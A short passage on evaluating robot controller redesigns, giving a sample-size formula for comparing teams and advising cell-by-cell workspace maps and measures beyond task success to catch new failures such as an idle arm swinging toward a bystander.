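$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

teams in each group. Suppose success in the failure region varies by 15 points between teams. Detecting a 20-point benefit would take about nine teams per group, but detecting a 10-point benefit would take about 35. This is expensive, though simulated robots would reduce the cost, and so would comparing teams that worked on the same controller.

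To check for new failures, the organisers should map each redesign's performance across the whole workspace, compare it with the original cell by cell, and retest any cell that has become worse. They should also record more than task success, because a robot could put every pen in its holder while its idle arm swings towards someone standing nearby.
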